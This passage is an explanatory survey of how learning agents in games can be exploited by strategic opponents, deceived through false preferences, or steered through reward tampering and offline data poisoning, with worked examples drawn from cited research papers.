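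A larger menu can hurt the learner. Any no-regret rule guarantees the learner at least the payoff it could secure against an opponent that only wanted to harm it, which is 0 in the 2-by-3 game. Suppose a menu includes an outcome that a no-swap-regret rule would exclude and that gives the learner only this minimum. Removing that outcome cannot hurt the learner, because an attacker who would have picked it must instead pick one that gives the learner at least as much. The attack on the 2-by-3 game produces such an outcome.

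The main theorem covers no-regret rules whose menus have finitely many corners. Such a rule is Pareto-optimal exactly when its menu has the same worst outcomes for the learner as the no-swap-regret menu. Every no-swap-regret rule is therefore Pareto-optimal. In some games, multiplicative weights and other follow-the-regularized-leader rules are dominated, though the rule that dominates them often still allows some swap regret.

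There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal rules, so a learner can choose among them. A learner with a guess about the attacker's payoffs can start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that it hopes the attacker will choose. It can then build a rule with the enlarged menu that still has low regret if the guess is wrong. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) studies how to choose a rule under this kind of uncertainty.

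### Limits of the protection

The Stackelberg value can itself be a bad outcome for the learner. Suppose the attacker proposes a split of ten points and the learner accepts or refuses without seeing it.

| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fair offer | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Greedy offer | (9, 1) | (0, 0) |

Accepting is always better within a single round, so any no-regret learner soon accepts nearly every time. The attacker then makes greedy offers and gets its Stackelberg value of 9, leaving the learner with 1. A learner that refused every offer after the first greedy one would do much better against an attacker who knew this, because the attacker would make fair offers until the last round. But this rule has high regret if the attacker makes greedy offers anyway, because the learner gets almost nothing when it could have had 1 per round by accepting. The choice between the rules depends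 on whether the attacker is likely to understand the threat.

Low swap regret may greatly reduce the attacker's payoff while barely raising the learner's. In the 2-by-3 game, it reduces the attacker's long-run average payoff from 0.99 to 0 but raises the learner's by at most 0.01.

The guarantee also covers only attacks made by playing the game. A learner calculates swap regret from the payoffs it observes, which an outsider may have altered. In the first section's example of reward poisoning, a no-swap-regret learner would move to Right as other learners do. Its swap regret would be low on the altered payoffs but high on the true ones.

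Finally, the protection takes time to work. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound for Blum and Mansour's method allows swap regret of about 2,100 points, or a fifth of a point per round, even ignoring the bound's constant factor. Slow learning can help against altered rewards, but here it gives an attacker more time to profit from the learner's mistakes. Low swap regret can also make the learner's payoffs easier to discover.

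## Misleading a learner with false preferences

If a player works out its best commitment by watching how its opponent responds, the opponent can mislead it by responding as if its own payoffs were different. Here the learner commits and the attacker best responds, which reverses their roles from the previous sections.

Much of the research concerns security games, in which a defender divides a few guards among several targets and an attacker strikes one of them. These models have helped schedule patrols for Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard. The defender chooses how often to guard each target. The attacker can observe these frequencies but does not know where the guards will be on the day it strikes.

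### One guard and two targets

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 point if a strike on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 points from a successful strike on A and 1 from a successful strike on B. Neither side gains or loses points from a failed strike.

Suppose the guard is at A with probability c and at B otherwise. Striking A is worth 3(1 − c) to the attacker and striking B is worth c, so an honest attacker strikes A when c is below 3/4 and B when c is above it. A defender can find this switching point by trying different values of c, and it does best by committing to c = 3/4, where the attacker strikes A.

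Now suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1 point. It switches to B as soon as c exceeds 1/2, and the defender concludes that the two targets are equally attractive.

| Attacker's behaviour | Guard at A | Guard at B | Target struck | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3/4 | 1/4 | A | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Pretends A is worth 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | A | −1/2 | 3/2 |

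The lie doubles the attacker's payoff and the defender's loss. Striking A does not expose the lie, because an attacker who really valued both targets equally would be indifferent between them and might also strike A.

### Why the zero-sum lie is often the best one

With the false value, the attacker's apparent gains equal the defender's losses, so the defender believes that the game is zero-sum. The defender's best commitment is then its max-min strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, if a lie leads the defender to a max-min strategy, no other lie earns the attacker more.

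1. Whatever the defender believes about the attacker, it will not choose a commitment that it expects to pay less than its max-min value, because it could play the max-min strategy instead. As long as the attacker keeps up the lie, the defender gets the payoff it expects.
2. The target that the attacker strikes must therefore have enough protection to give the defender at least that value. In the example the value is −1/2, so the guard must be at that target at least half the time.
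3. There is a max-min strategy that gives every target only this minimum protection, or none if it needs none. The attacker can then strike whichever target it really prefers, with the least protection that any lie could obtain there.

If the defender's max-min strategy guards every target some, but not all, of the time, an attacker's claim to be a zero-sum opponent is always an optimal lie. The lie is also easy to believe, because defenders expect attackers to have preferences opposite to their own.

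The defender can compute its max-min strategy from its own payoffs, so it has gained nothing from the learning phase that it could not have worked out alone. The attacker, however, needs to know the defender's payoffs to choose which false preferences to present.

### Committing to a policy

The defender can do better by deciding in advance how it will react to what it learns. Gan, Guo and colleagues call this plan a policy, and it specifies a defender strategy for every type of attacker, meaning every set of payoffs the attacker might appear to have. If an attacker of some type would be indifferent between targets, the policy also specifies which one that attacker should strike, and the defender can enforce this choice by guarding that target slightly less. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which type to imitate.

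Suppose the defender in the example knows that the attacker values A at either 3 or 1. If the attacker seems to value A at 3, the defender guards A and B with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, as before. If the attacker seems to value A at 1, the defender guards A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.49. An attacker that values A at 3 now has to strike B to imitate the other type, which earns it 0.51 points. It would earn 0.75 points by being honest, so it no longer has a reason to lie. An attacker that really values A at 1 has no reason to lie either, and the policy lowers the defender's payoff against it by only 0.01 points.

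The adjustment has to depend on the attacker's apparent type. If the defender always cut the guard's time at B by one percentage point, to 24%, an honest attacker who valued A at 3 would strike B.

Gan, Guo and colleagues measure a policy's efficiency as its smallest ratio, across attacker types, of the defender's payoff under the policy to the payoff the defender would get if that type were honest. They first add a constant to make all payoffs non-negative. Comparing policies by the defender's worst payoff would not be useful, because no policy can earn more than the max-min value against an attacker whose interests really are opposed to the defender's.

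In the example, adding 1 point makes the payoffs against honest attackers 0.75 and 0.5. A defender who ignores the possibility of lying gets 0.5 from both types, so its efficiency is 0.5/0.75, or 67%. The policy above gets 0.75 and 0.49, for an efficiency of 98%. These percentages depend on the constant added, so they can rank policies for one game but are little help in judging which of two games is more dangerous.

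In security games with a finite list of types, an efficient method finds the best policy by testing whether given efficiencies are achievable. Each test starts with the types against which the defender would do best if the attacker were honest. For each type, the method calculates how much protection each target needs to give the defender the share of its honest payoff that the efficiency requires, and to stop the types already considered from imitating this one. It never gives a target more protection than the target would have against an honest attacker of that type. Repeating the test with different efficiencies finds the highest achievable one, and the resulting policy makes honesty optimal for every type.

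For an infinite or unknown list, they suggest a simpler policy. The defender keeps the commitment it has learned but randomises which of the tied targets the attacker should strike, favouring those where a strike harms the defender less. In the example, an attacker pretending that A is worth 1 would have to strike A and B equally often. It would average 1 point, which is less than 1.5 but more than the 0.75 it gets by being honest.

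Gan, Guo and colleagues tested these policies in simulated games with 100 attacker types, some with 50 targets and 10 guards, and averaged at least 50 runs for each result. When the types were random, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. When they always included a zero-sum type, a defender who ignored deception did much worse than one using the best policy, whose efficiency was sometimes close to 100%. The simpler policy usually fell in between. The size of the loss therefore depends largely on whether the defender would believe that an attacker is zero-sum.

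### Which outcomes a liar can reach

The attacker's best lie may be quite different in other games. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) consider a learner that will accept any payoffs as genuine. They show that the attacker can induce an outcome, meaning the learner's commitment and the attacker's response, if and only if it gives the learner at least its max-min value.

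The attacker can't push the learner below its max-min value, for the same reason as in security games. To induce any outcome that gives the learner at least that value, the attacker could respond as it wants when the learner makes the desired commitment, and respond to every other commitment in the way that is worst for the learner. No other commitment would then appear to give the learner more than its max-min value. But this behaviour might not match any payoff table, and a careful learner could notice. The difficult part of the proof is constructing a table of false payoffs that leads to the same outcome.

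The attacker can find the best false payoffs in polynomial time. For each of its own actions, it solves a linear program to find the learner's commitment that maximizes the attacker's true payoff while giving the learner at least its max-min value. It then picks the best of these outcomes and constructs false payoffs that lead the learner to it.

The following game, adapted from one of theirs, shows how much a lie can change the outcome. The learner chooses the row, and the learner's payoff is listed first.

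| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 0) | (0, 0.1) |
| Bottom | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) |

An honest attacker chooses Left as long as the learner plays Bottom at least 10% of the time. The learner therefore plays Top 90% of the time, which gives the learner a payoff of 0.9 and the attacker 0.1. If the attacker pretends that Right is worth 0.99 to them, the learner has to play Bottom 99% of the time to make the attacker choose Left. The learner's payoff then falls to 0.01 and the attacker's rises to 0.99.

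Claiming that Right is worth 1 would be riskier. Every commitment would then appear to give the learner 0, so the learner might not choose the one the attacker wants. Birmpas and colleagues prove that an attacker can usually avoid such ties and still get as close as it likes to its best outcome. The possible exceptions are games in which two of the learner's actions tie for its highest payoff against the same response.

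Deception can also help the learner. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a prisoner's dilemma as an example. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. An honest attacker always defects, so the learner does too. If the attacker pretends to prefer mutual cooperation to defecting alone, the learner can commit to cooperating, and both get −1 instead of −2.

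The size of this lie matters when the learner can commit to a mixed strategy. In an example from Gan, Xu and colleagues, the attacker claims that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to it. The learner then needs to cooperate only half the time to get the attacker to cooperate, and the attacker's true payoff is still −2. If the attacker instead claims a value of 0.01, the learner has to cooperate about 99% of the time, and both players average about −1.

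### Defending against lies in general games

Gan, Xu and colleagues study policies for learners who know their opponent's possible types and how likely each one is. In one example, a ranger protects two conservation areas from a poacher who is equally likely to be either of two types. If both types behaved honestly, the ranger would average 0.25 points. But one type gains by imitating the other, so a ranger who trusts what it learns averages 0. The ranger also averages 0 if it ignores the poacher's behaviour and commits to the best single strategy against both types. With a policy of the kind they study, the ranger averages 0.2475. The policy leads the imitated type to strike the area that the imitator would not want to strike, which lowers the ranger's score by 0.005 points whenever it faces the imitated type.

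The best policy that makes honesty optimal is provably never worse than the best single commitment. In one game, a learner who ignores deception gets an arbitrarily small fraction of what it could get with a policy.

Finding the best policy can be hard outside security games. With k types and payoffs between 0 and 1, a simple method guarantees at least 1/k of the best policy's payoff by concentrating on one type. No efficient method can guarantee a substantially larger share unless P = NP, even if the attacker has only three actions. The proofs use the independent-set problem, as does the proof that attacks on mean-based learners are hard to plan.

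The learner's problem is easy when the number of types is small and fixed. It is also easy if the learner only uses policies that make honesty optimal and can respond to each apparent type with a lottery over outcomes, which may also increase its payoff. The liar still generally has the easier problem, because it can compute its best lie efficiently in any game where the learner will believe any payoffs.

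### Users who mislead their own agents

In online markets, people often enter their costs or valuations into a learning agent that plays on their behalf. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether users should report these values truthfully to their own agents. The agents are no-regret learners, which respond well to how the others have played but do not account for how their own play changes what the others do. A user can account for this effect by giving the agent false payoffs.

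The 2-by-2 game from the first section is a simple example. If both users are honest, the row agent learns to play Top, the column agent responds with Left, and each user gets 1. Suppose the row user tells its agent that the payoff for playing Bottom against Left is 10, when it is really 0. The game the agents now play has only a mixed equilibrium, and their average play approaches it. In this equilibrium, the row agent plays Top half the time, which makes the column agent indifferent between its actions. The column agent plays Left 10% of the time, which makes the row agent indifferent according to its false payoffs.

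The row user's true average payoff rises from 1 to 2.3, while the column user's falls to 0.5. A larger lie brings the row user closer to its Stackelberg value of 2.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove a general version of this result for two-player games in which one player has an action that is best whatever the other does. If that player's Stackelberg outcome differs from the Nash equilibrium, the player can gain by misleading its own agent, provided it can misreport its payoffs freely enough.

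In the main worked example, two firms each decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each firm's cost is 1/2 per unit. Each user declares a cost to its agent, and the agents' average play approaches the equilibrium for the declared costs.

| Declared costs (firm 1, firm 2) | Output (firm 1, firm 2) | Price | Firm 1's true profit | Firm 2's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
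| 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

If firm 2 is honest, firm 1 does best by declaring a cost of 3/8. Its agent then produces more than it should at the true cost. If firm 2's output stayed at 1/6, this would reduce firm 1's profit from 1/36 to 1/48. But firm 2's agent responds to the lower price by producing less, so firm 1's profit rises to 1/32, the same as if it had publicly committed to an output of 1/4.

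Firm 2's user has the same incentive. When each firm's lie is the best reply to the other's, both declare 2/5 and earn 28% less than if both had been honest. Buyers benefit from the lower price. More generally, if both firms stay in the market, neither earns more than it would if both were honest. Sometimes the firm with lower costs can raise its own profit by driving its rival out. Honesty is stable only if one firm would produce nothing anyway or if both have zero costs.

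In games like matching pennies, two users who both lie about their preferences can end up with the same payoffs as if both were honest. In one variant, honest users get payoffs of 1/5 and 1/3. The first user can raise its payoff to 1/3 by lying alone, but once each user's lie is the best reply to the other's, the payoffs return to 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that such lies lead back to the honest payoffs in every 2-by-2 game of this kind.

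These theorems describe the long-run play of any no-regret agents, but only in games with a single coarse correlated equilibrium. In games with more than one, the average play of some no-regret agents never stabilizes. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated multiplicative-weights agents with honest users in the matching pennies variant. After 50,000 rounds, each agent's action frequencies were within about half a percentage point of equilibrium.

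A learning rule with low swap regret would not protect firm 2, because firm 1 gains by reaching its Stackelberg value, and such a rule still allows that. Firm 2's agent sees firm 1's real output and responds well to it and, unlike the defender in a security game, has no false beliefs about its opponent.

### Keeping up the lie

The work on security games assumes that the attacker always acts according to its false type. In the two-target game, the attacker loses nothing by doing so once the defender has committed, because striking A is consistent with that type. The defender's policy, however, relies on the attacker continuing to act this way. If the defender guards A half the time and B 49% of the time, the attacker has to strike B to remain consistent, but it would get 1.5 points by striking A instead. Gan, Guo and colleagues argue that such a switch would reveal the deception, but this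 would not deter an attacker who plans to strike only once.

They also ignore what each side gains or loses during the learning phase, on the grounds that it should be short compared with the time the defender spends using what it has learned. Lying can lose the attacker points in this phase. If the defender tries guarding A with probability 5/8, a liar in the two-target game has to strike B for 0.625 points instead of A for 1.125. It loses half a point in that round but later gains 0.75 per round from the lie. The lie therefore produces a net gain unless the learning phase contains many such rounds or the defender soon stops using the result.

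A defender who does not trust the data can avoid learning altogether by choosing a strategy that works well for a range of possible payoffs, or one based on prior estimates of how likely each type is. These strategies are immune to lies but usually earn less than a good policy. Birmpas and colleagues suggest studying liars who can depart from their true payoffs only by a limited amount. They leave open whether such a liar could still compute its best lie efficiently, and how much a learner can lose to deception in general.

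### Deceiving a learner that follows

*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which the attacker commits to strategies and the learner responds using an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. This bandit rule picks the action with the highest average past reward plus an uncertainty bonus, which is larger for actions tried less often. The attacker first plays so that a target action rewards the learner well, raising that action's average. It then switches to a strategy that benefits the attacker and against which the target action is no longer the learner's best response.

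This resembles the attack on the 2-by-3 game, where the attacker also prepared the learner before taking its profit. The attacker does not alter any rewards, and the learner has accurate information about past payoffs, but it wrongly assumes that those payoffs will continue. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* proves that the attacker gets strictly more than its Stackelberg value in games that meet certain conditions, including that the attacker can make the chosen action attractive and can then profit from the learner's continued use of it.

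## Tampering with rewards and recorded data

An outsider who can change the players' payoffs can alter the game so that they learn to produce the outcome the outsider wants. The outsider doesn't have to outplay or deceive them. Research on these attacks therefore concentrates on the attack budget, which depends mainly on which payoffs the outsider can change and whether the players are still learning at the time.

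### Promises that never come due

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an outsider that can influence a game only by promising extra payments for particular outcomes, and the players believe these promises. The outsider cannot change the rules, force or forbid actions, or collect fines. It assumes only that no player uses a weakly dominated action, and the players are not learners. The number k is the amount the outsider actually has to pay once the players have responded.

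This amount can be zero. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. An outsider who wants them both to choose B promises 3 points to any player who chooses B alone. A player who chooses B now gets 3 instead of 2 if the other chooses A, and 1 instead of 0 if the other chooses B. Both players therefore choose B and get half of what they would get if both chose A, and the outsider never has to give out the 3 points. A similar promise could move the players from B to A, again without the outsider giving out any points.

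The trick works because choosing B together was already a Nash equilibrium. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) credits Monderer and Tennenholtz with observing that only Nash equilibria can be induced for free. If a player gains by deviating from an outcome, promising payments at other outcomes cannot reduce that gain, so the outsider must pay at the outcome itself.

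### Redesigning a prisoner's dilemma

Learners have to try actions to learn their payoffs, so an outsider who promises them payments must make some of those payments. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) study how much an outsider, the "designer", must change payoffs to guide no-regret learners to a target outcome when it can lower payoffs as well as raise them. The designer leaves the payoffs at the target outcome alone and changes the others so that each player's target action is strictly the best, whatever the other players do. The learners then settle on the target, so the designer has to alter the payoffs they receive only while they explore.

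In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. To get both players to cooperate, the designer changes the 5 and the 0 to 2 each.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | (3, 3) | (0, 5) → (2, 2) |
| Defect | (5, 0) → (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

In the original game, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 point more against a defector. After the change, cooperating earns 1 point more in both cases, so each round in which a player defects adds 1 to its regret. A player with regret R has therefore defected in R rounds. The designer changes payoffs only when exactly one player defects, altering one player's payoff by 3 and the other's by 2. If neither player's regret exceeds R, this happens in at most 2R rounds and the changes total at most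 10R points, which is sublinear in the number of rounds for no-regret learners.

For two learners that use multiplicative weights with η = 0.01, the attack requires about 500 points in total over 10,000 rounds. On average, both learners cooperate in about 9,880 of those rounds, and exactly one defects in about 100, nearly all early in the game. Continuing to a million rounds would add almost nothing to the 500 points.

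This way of counting includes only changes to payoffs that the players actually receive. If every altered entry in the table counted, which Ma and colleagues mention as a plausible alternative, the designer's cost would be 10 points in every round and therefore linear in T.

Their general recipe works for any number of players. Suppose there are M players, and d of them choose their target actions. If a player's payoff at the target outcome is v, the designer gives that player

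- v + (1 − d/M)ρ if it chose its target action
- v − (d/M)ρ if it did not.

When everyone chooses the target, d equals M and each player gets its original payoff. Otherwise, a player's target action is always better than its other actions by (1 − 1/M)ρ. ρ must be small enough to keep all payoffs within the game's normal range, so v must lie strictly inside that range.

Ma and colleagues simulated four games with players who used EXP3.P, a no-regret rule for bandit feedback. The table shows the share of rounds in which the players chose the target, with the average cost per round in brackets.

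| Game and target | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: both stay silent | 85% (0.71) | 94% (0.28) | 98% (0.09) | 99% (0.03) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: all three players volunteer | 60% (0.98) | 82% (0.44) | 94% (0.15) | 98% (0.05) |
| Shared pasture: both farmers graze 10 sheep | 41% (9.4) | 77% (4.2) | 92% (1.4) | 98% (0.5) |
| Rock-paper-scissors: Rock against Paper | 34% (1.7) | 60% (1.2) | 76% (0.73) | 88% (0.40) |

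The games use different payoff scales, so the costs are comparable within a row but not between rows. In three of the games, the designer could be a benevolent planner. In the shared pasture, for example, each farmer would graze 12 sheep in equilibrium, but the farmers would earn more in total if each grazed 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ma and colleagues imagine a mafia boss who wants two suspects to stay silent.

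Rock-paper-scissors is harder because a player whose target action always loses already gets the lowest possible payoff, so the designer cannot make its other actions worse and has to soften the loss instead. Ma and colleagues start with a game in which the target is clearly best and gradually shift to one in which every outcome pays the same as the target outcome originally did. By round 10 million in their simulation, the row player loses 0.96 points if it plays Rock against Paper and 0.98 if it plays anything else. The softening shrinks slowly enough for the learners to keep responding to the difference. With EXP3.P, the total change to the payoffs players receive over T rounds grows like T^(3/4), compared with √T for the simpler recipe.

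A loss of 0.96 would look strange in a game where players can only win, lose or tie. The designer can disguise it by reporting only wins and losses, drawn at random with the same average. In simulations this worked almost as well, and the players chose the target in 88% of 10 million rounds.

### When the outsider can only pay

Zhang and colleagues study a mediator who can pay no-regret learners but cannot reduce their payoffs. Suppose it wants both players to cooperate in the original prisoner's dilemma. A player who meets a cooperator gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. The mediator cannot lower the 5, so it has to add at least 2 to the payoff for cooperating. If it paid a player less than that on average while both cooperated in nearly every round, that player's regret for not always defecting would grow linearly with the number of rounds, which a no-regret rule does not allow.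 The mediator therefore has to pay the two players a total of about 4 points per round, or 40,000 over 10,000 rounds, compared with about 500 for the designer in the previous example.

This does not contradict Ma and colleagues' result. Their designer removes the incentive to defect by changing outcomes that the players rarely reach. At the outcome the players reach nearly all the time, the mediator has to offer them more than they would gain by defecting. An attacker who can only offer bribes faces the same problem as the mediator, but one who can falsify or confiscate winnings can use the designer's method.

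The mediator can do much better if its target is a Nash equilibrium in single actions. In a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues have it pay each player who chooses the target action

α + 1 if any other player deviates, and α otherwise.

The extra point compensates a player when others fail to cooperate. It makes the target action at least as good as any alternative, and the small bonus α makes it strictly better. The mediator pays α in almost every round, so a smaller α reduces that expense. But a learner with regret R can stray from the target in up to R/α rounds, so a smaller α also allows more mistakes, which require more compensation. The total payment is lowest when α is of order √(R/T). If R grows like √T, the average payment per round then shrinks like T^(−1/4).

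The theorem's limit on the mediator's average payment falls slowly as the number of rounds grows. For two players with a regret bound of √T, the limit is still 0.18 points per player per round over a million rounds.

No fixed total budget is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game that has a good and a bad equilibrium. The players start at the bad one and stay there until the mediator's offers make it unstable. When this happens, some outcome must carry total payments of more than half a point. The players choose that outcome, collect the money and return to the bad equilibrium as soon as it is stable again. A mediator with a budget of B can afford fewer than 2B such rounds. The players' regret stays of order √T, so this behaviour is consistent with a no-regret rule.

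Steering is harder in games where players move in sequence. If the mediator sees only the moves that players make, no fixed cap on payments per round is large enough for every such game. Zhang and colleagues give a method whose largest payments grow like T^(1/8), while the average payment still shrinks to zero. If the target equilibrium is mixed, payments alone can fail, and the mediator may also need to recommend actions to the players.

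The mediator in these results knows the players' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) gives an efficient method for an outsider who initially knows nothing about the payoffs to learn them from how no-regret players respond to payments. The outsider can learn only the differences between the payoffs of a player's actions, but these are enough to steer the players with bribes.

### Games with several states

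In a Markov game, the players' actions affect both their immediate rewards and the state in which they play next. The game is tabular if its states and actions are few enough to list in a table. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai study tabular Markov games in which an attacker can change the rewards before the players receive them, the players' actions before they reach the game, or both. All rewards, including altered ones, must lie between 0 and 1.

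An attacker who changes only the players' actions can fail even in a game with a single state. Suppose both players get 1 if they both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if neither does. The attacker wants both to defect. When a player cooperates, the attacker can replace the players' actions, but every combination gives them at least 0.1, the reward for joint defection, so cooperating never looks worse than defecting together. To make defecting look better, the attacker would have to replace joint defection with a more rewarding combination in a fixed share of rounds, so the total amount of tampering would grow in proportion to T.

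Changing only rewards can fail when the target leads to a bad state. Liu and Lai give a game with two steps.

- If both players defect in the first step, they each get 0.2. They then have a 90% chance of reaching a state where joint defection pays 0.1 each and a 10% chance of reaching one where it pays 0.9.
- If either player cooperates in the first step, these chances are reversed.

The attacker wants the players to defect in both steps. This earns each of them 0.2 in the first step and an average of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 in the second, for a total of 0.38. A player who cooperates first and then defects averages 0.82 in the second step alone, so cooperating first still looks better even if the attacker lowers its first-step reward to 0. The attacker therefore has to alter the rewards that players receive while defecting as intended, and has to keep doing so for as long as they play.

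The mixed attack avoids both problems. The attacker intervenes only when a player deviates from its target action, substituting the target action and reporting a reward of 0. The player's choice then has no effect on the next state, so the player loses its immediate reward and gains nothing later by deviating. If target actions always give a reward of at least r, each deviation adds at least r to a player's regret. With m players who each have regret of at most R, the attacker intervenes at most mR/r times. Changing an action counts as 1 and changing a reward as at most 1, so the changes total at most 2mR/r. In the two-step game, where r is 0.1, this bound is 40R.

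The attacker does not need to know the game or the learning rule, but it must be able to replace any action the players choose before it reaches the game. Since only target actions reach the game from the first round, the learners' beliefs hardly affect the outcome. Teaching the players to choose the target actions themselves only means that the attacker no longer has to replace them.

An attacker can succeed in some games by changing only the rewards. In a game with one step, the target only has to give every player more than the lowest possible reward. With more steps, the target's reward at each step also has to exceed the number of remaining steps multiplied by the spread between the highest and lowest rewards. This offsets anything a player might gain later by deviating now. Few long games are likely to meet this condition.

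Liu and Lai tested the attacks on V-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which each player learns separately, in simulations of 10 million episodes of the two-step game. When the target was for the players to defect everywhere, the total amount of tampering grew sublinearly in T for the mixed attack, but in proportion to T for attacks that changed only rewards or only actions. With an easier target, cooperating except in the state where joint defection gives a reward of 0.9, it grew sublinearly for all three attacks.

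An attacker may also know its goal but not which target would achieve it. In Liu and Lai's attack for this case, the attacker first searches for a good target by choosing all the players' actions and reporting a reward of 1 every time, so that the players learn nothing. Once it has found one, it switches to the mixed attack. Against V-learning over K episodes, this strategy can keep both the total amount of tampering and the attacker's shortfall relative to the best target at most on the order of K^(2/3).

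### Editing a dataset

Some agents learn from records of past play instead of playing. An attacker who edits these records before the agents see them does not have to react to anyone's actions. But the attacker also cannot rely on the agents to avoid the altered outcomes, and every record it changes adds to the total amount of tampering.

In *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues treat the attack as an optimization problem. Each record lists the action and reward of every player, and all rewards lie between −b and b. The learners estimate the payoffs by averaging the records for each combination of actions. The attacker chooses new rewards that minimise the total size of the changes, subject to two conditions:

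- For each player, and for every combination of the others' actions, the average reward for the target action is higher than that for any other action by at least a margin ι.
- Every altered reward lies between −b and b.

A solution exists if ι is at most 2b, because the attacker could set every reward for a target action to b and every other reward to −b. The problem is a linear program, so standard software can find the smallest edit. The attacker only needs to assume that the learners avoid dominated actions.

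In the original prisoner's dilemma, the attacker again wants both players to cooperate. There are ten records for each of the four combinations of actions, rewards lie between −5 and 5, and the margin is 1.

| The other player | Average for defecting | Average for cooperating | Change in the averages | Total over ten records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 5 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Defects | 1 | 0 | 2 | 20 |

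For instance, the attacker can lower the average reward for a lone defector from 5 to 2 and raise the average for a lone cooperator from 0 to 2, as in the redesigned game. This requires changing the rewards by 50 points per player, or 100 in total.

Unlike the designer of a live game, the attacker has no particular reason to leave the reward for the target outcome unchanged. It could just as well raise the reward for joint cooperation, up to the limit of 5. The best choice depends on how many records each combination of actions has. If the dataset contained only one record of a player defecting against a cooperator, the attacker could change that record by 3 points instead of making changes that total 30 points.

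### Learners that allow for uncertainty

A careful learner knows that an average of ten records may be inaccurate. Wu and colleagues assume that such a learner treats any payoff within ρ of the average as plausible. The attacker does not know which plausible game the learner will use, so it must make the target action best in all of them. The lowest plausible payoff for the target action must exceed the highest plausible payoff for any other action by ι, which adds 2ρ to every change in the averages. With ρ = 0.5, the changes in the example rise from 3 and 2 to 4 and 3, and the total change to the records rises from 100 to 140.

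If every combination has the same ρ, a solution now exists when ι is at most 2b − 2ρ. This condition can rule out attacks on small datasets. For the example, a standard formula that Wu and colleagues use gives ρ ≈ 6.6 at 95% confidence. The ranges of plausible payoffs then overlap even if the attacker sets the target action's rewards to 5 and the others to −5. The attack becomes possible with about 22 records per combination, and with 1,000 records ρ falls to about 0.66.

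Caution therefore protects learners best when they have little data. It only prevents the attacker from being certain of success, because a learner that picks one game from the plausible set may still pick one that suits the attacker. In a Markov game with H steps, the uncertainty accumulates, and the condition becomes ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ.

The attacker can also fail if the records omit some combination of actions, because no edit can then change what some learners believe about it. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of players. With ten players who have two actions each, every player's target action must be best against 512 combinations of the others' actions, which makes 5,120 comparisons. Wu and colleagues prove that in some datasets the attacker has to edit rewards for all of them. In the live games that Ma and colleagues study, the total change the attacker must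 make grows only polynomially with the number of players, because the learners never play most of the combinations.

### Faking a unique equilibrium

An attacker may only need to make an action best against what the other players actually do, rather than everything they might do, because that is enough for an equilibrium. In the example dataset, the attacker could stop after changing the average for a lone defector from 5 to 2, which changes the rewards by a total of 60 points instead of 100. Joint cooperation would then be a Nash equilibrium, but joint defection would still be one too, and the learners might choose it.

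*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, by the same group, avoids this problem by considering only two-player zero-sum games. In these games, an equilibrium where each player uses a single action is the only equilibrium exactly when it is strict, meaning that each player would do worse by switching to any other action. A strict equilibrium is unique because, in a zero-sum game, if (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, so is (x, y′). Suppose the target is strict and there is another equilibrium in which the row player uses x. Then x combined with the column player's target action is also an equilibrium. The row player's only best response to that action is its own target action, so x must be that target action. The same argument applies to the column player.

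The attacker therefore has to satisfy conditions only on the target's row and column of the payoff table, but in every game that the victims might infer from the data. This set contains a single game if the victims use plain averages, or a range of games around those averages if they allow for uncertainty. The attacker does not need to know how the victims choose among these games. If it can describe the set by upper and lower limits on each payoff, it can again find the smallest edit with a linear program.

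In one example, the attacker wants both players to choose Rock in rock-paper-scissors. The dataset has one record for each of the five combinations that include Rock, and the margin is 0.01. The rewards below are the row player's.

| | Rock–Rock | Rock–Paper | Rock–Scissors | Paper–Rock | Scissors–Rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Altered reward | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.01 | −1 |

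The attacker changes the recorded rewards by a total of 2.02 so that Paper loses narrowly to Rock. Neither player then sees a reason to switch from Rock, although in the real game either could win every round by playing Paper against it. The earlier attack would not work here because four combinations of moves have no records.

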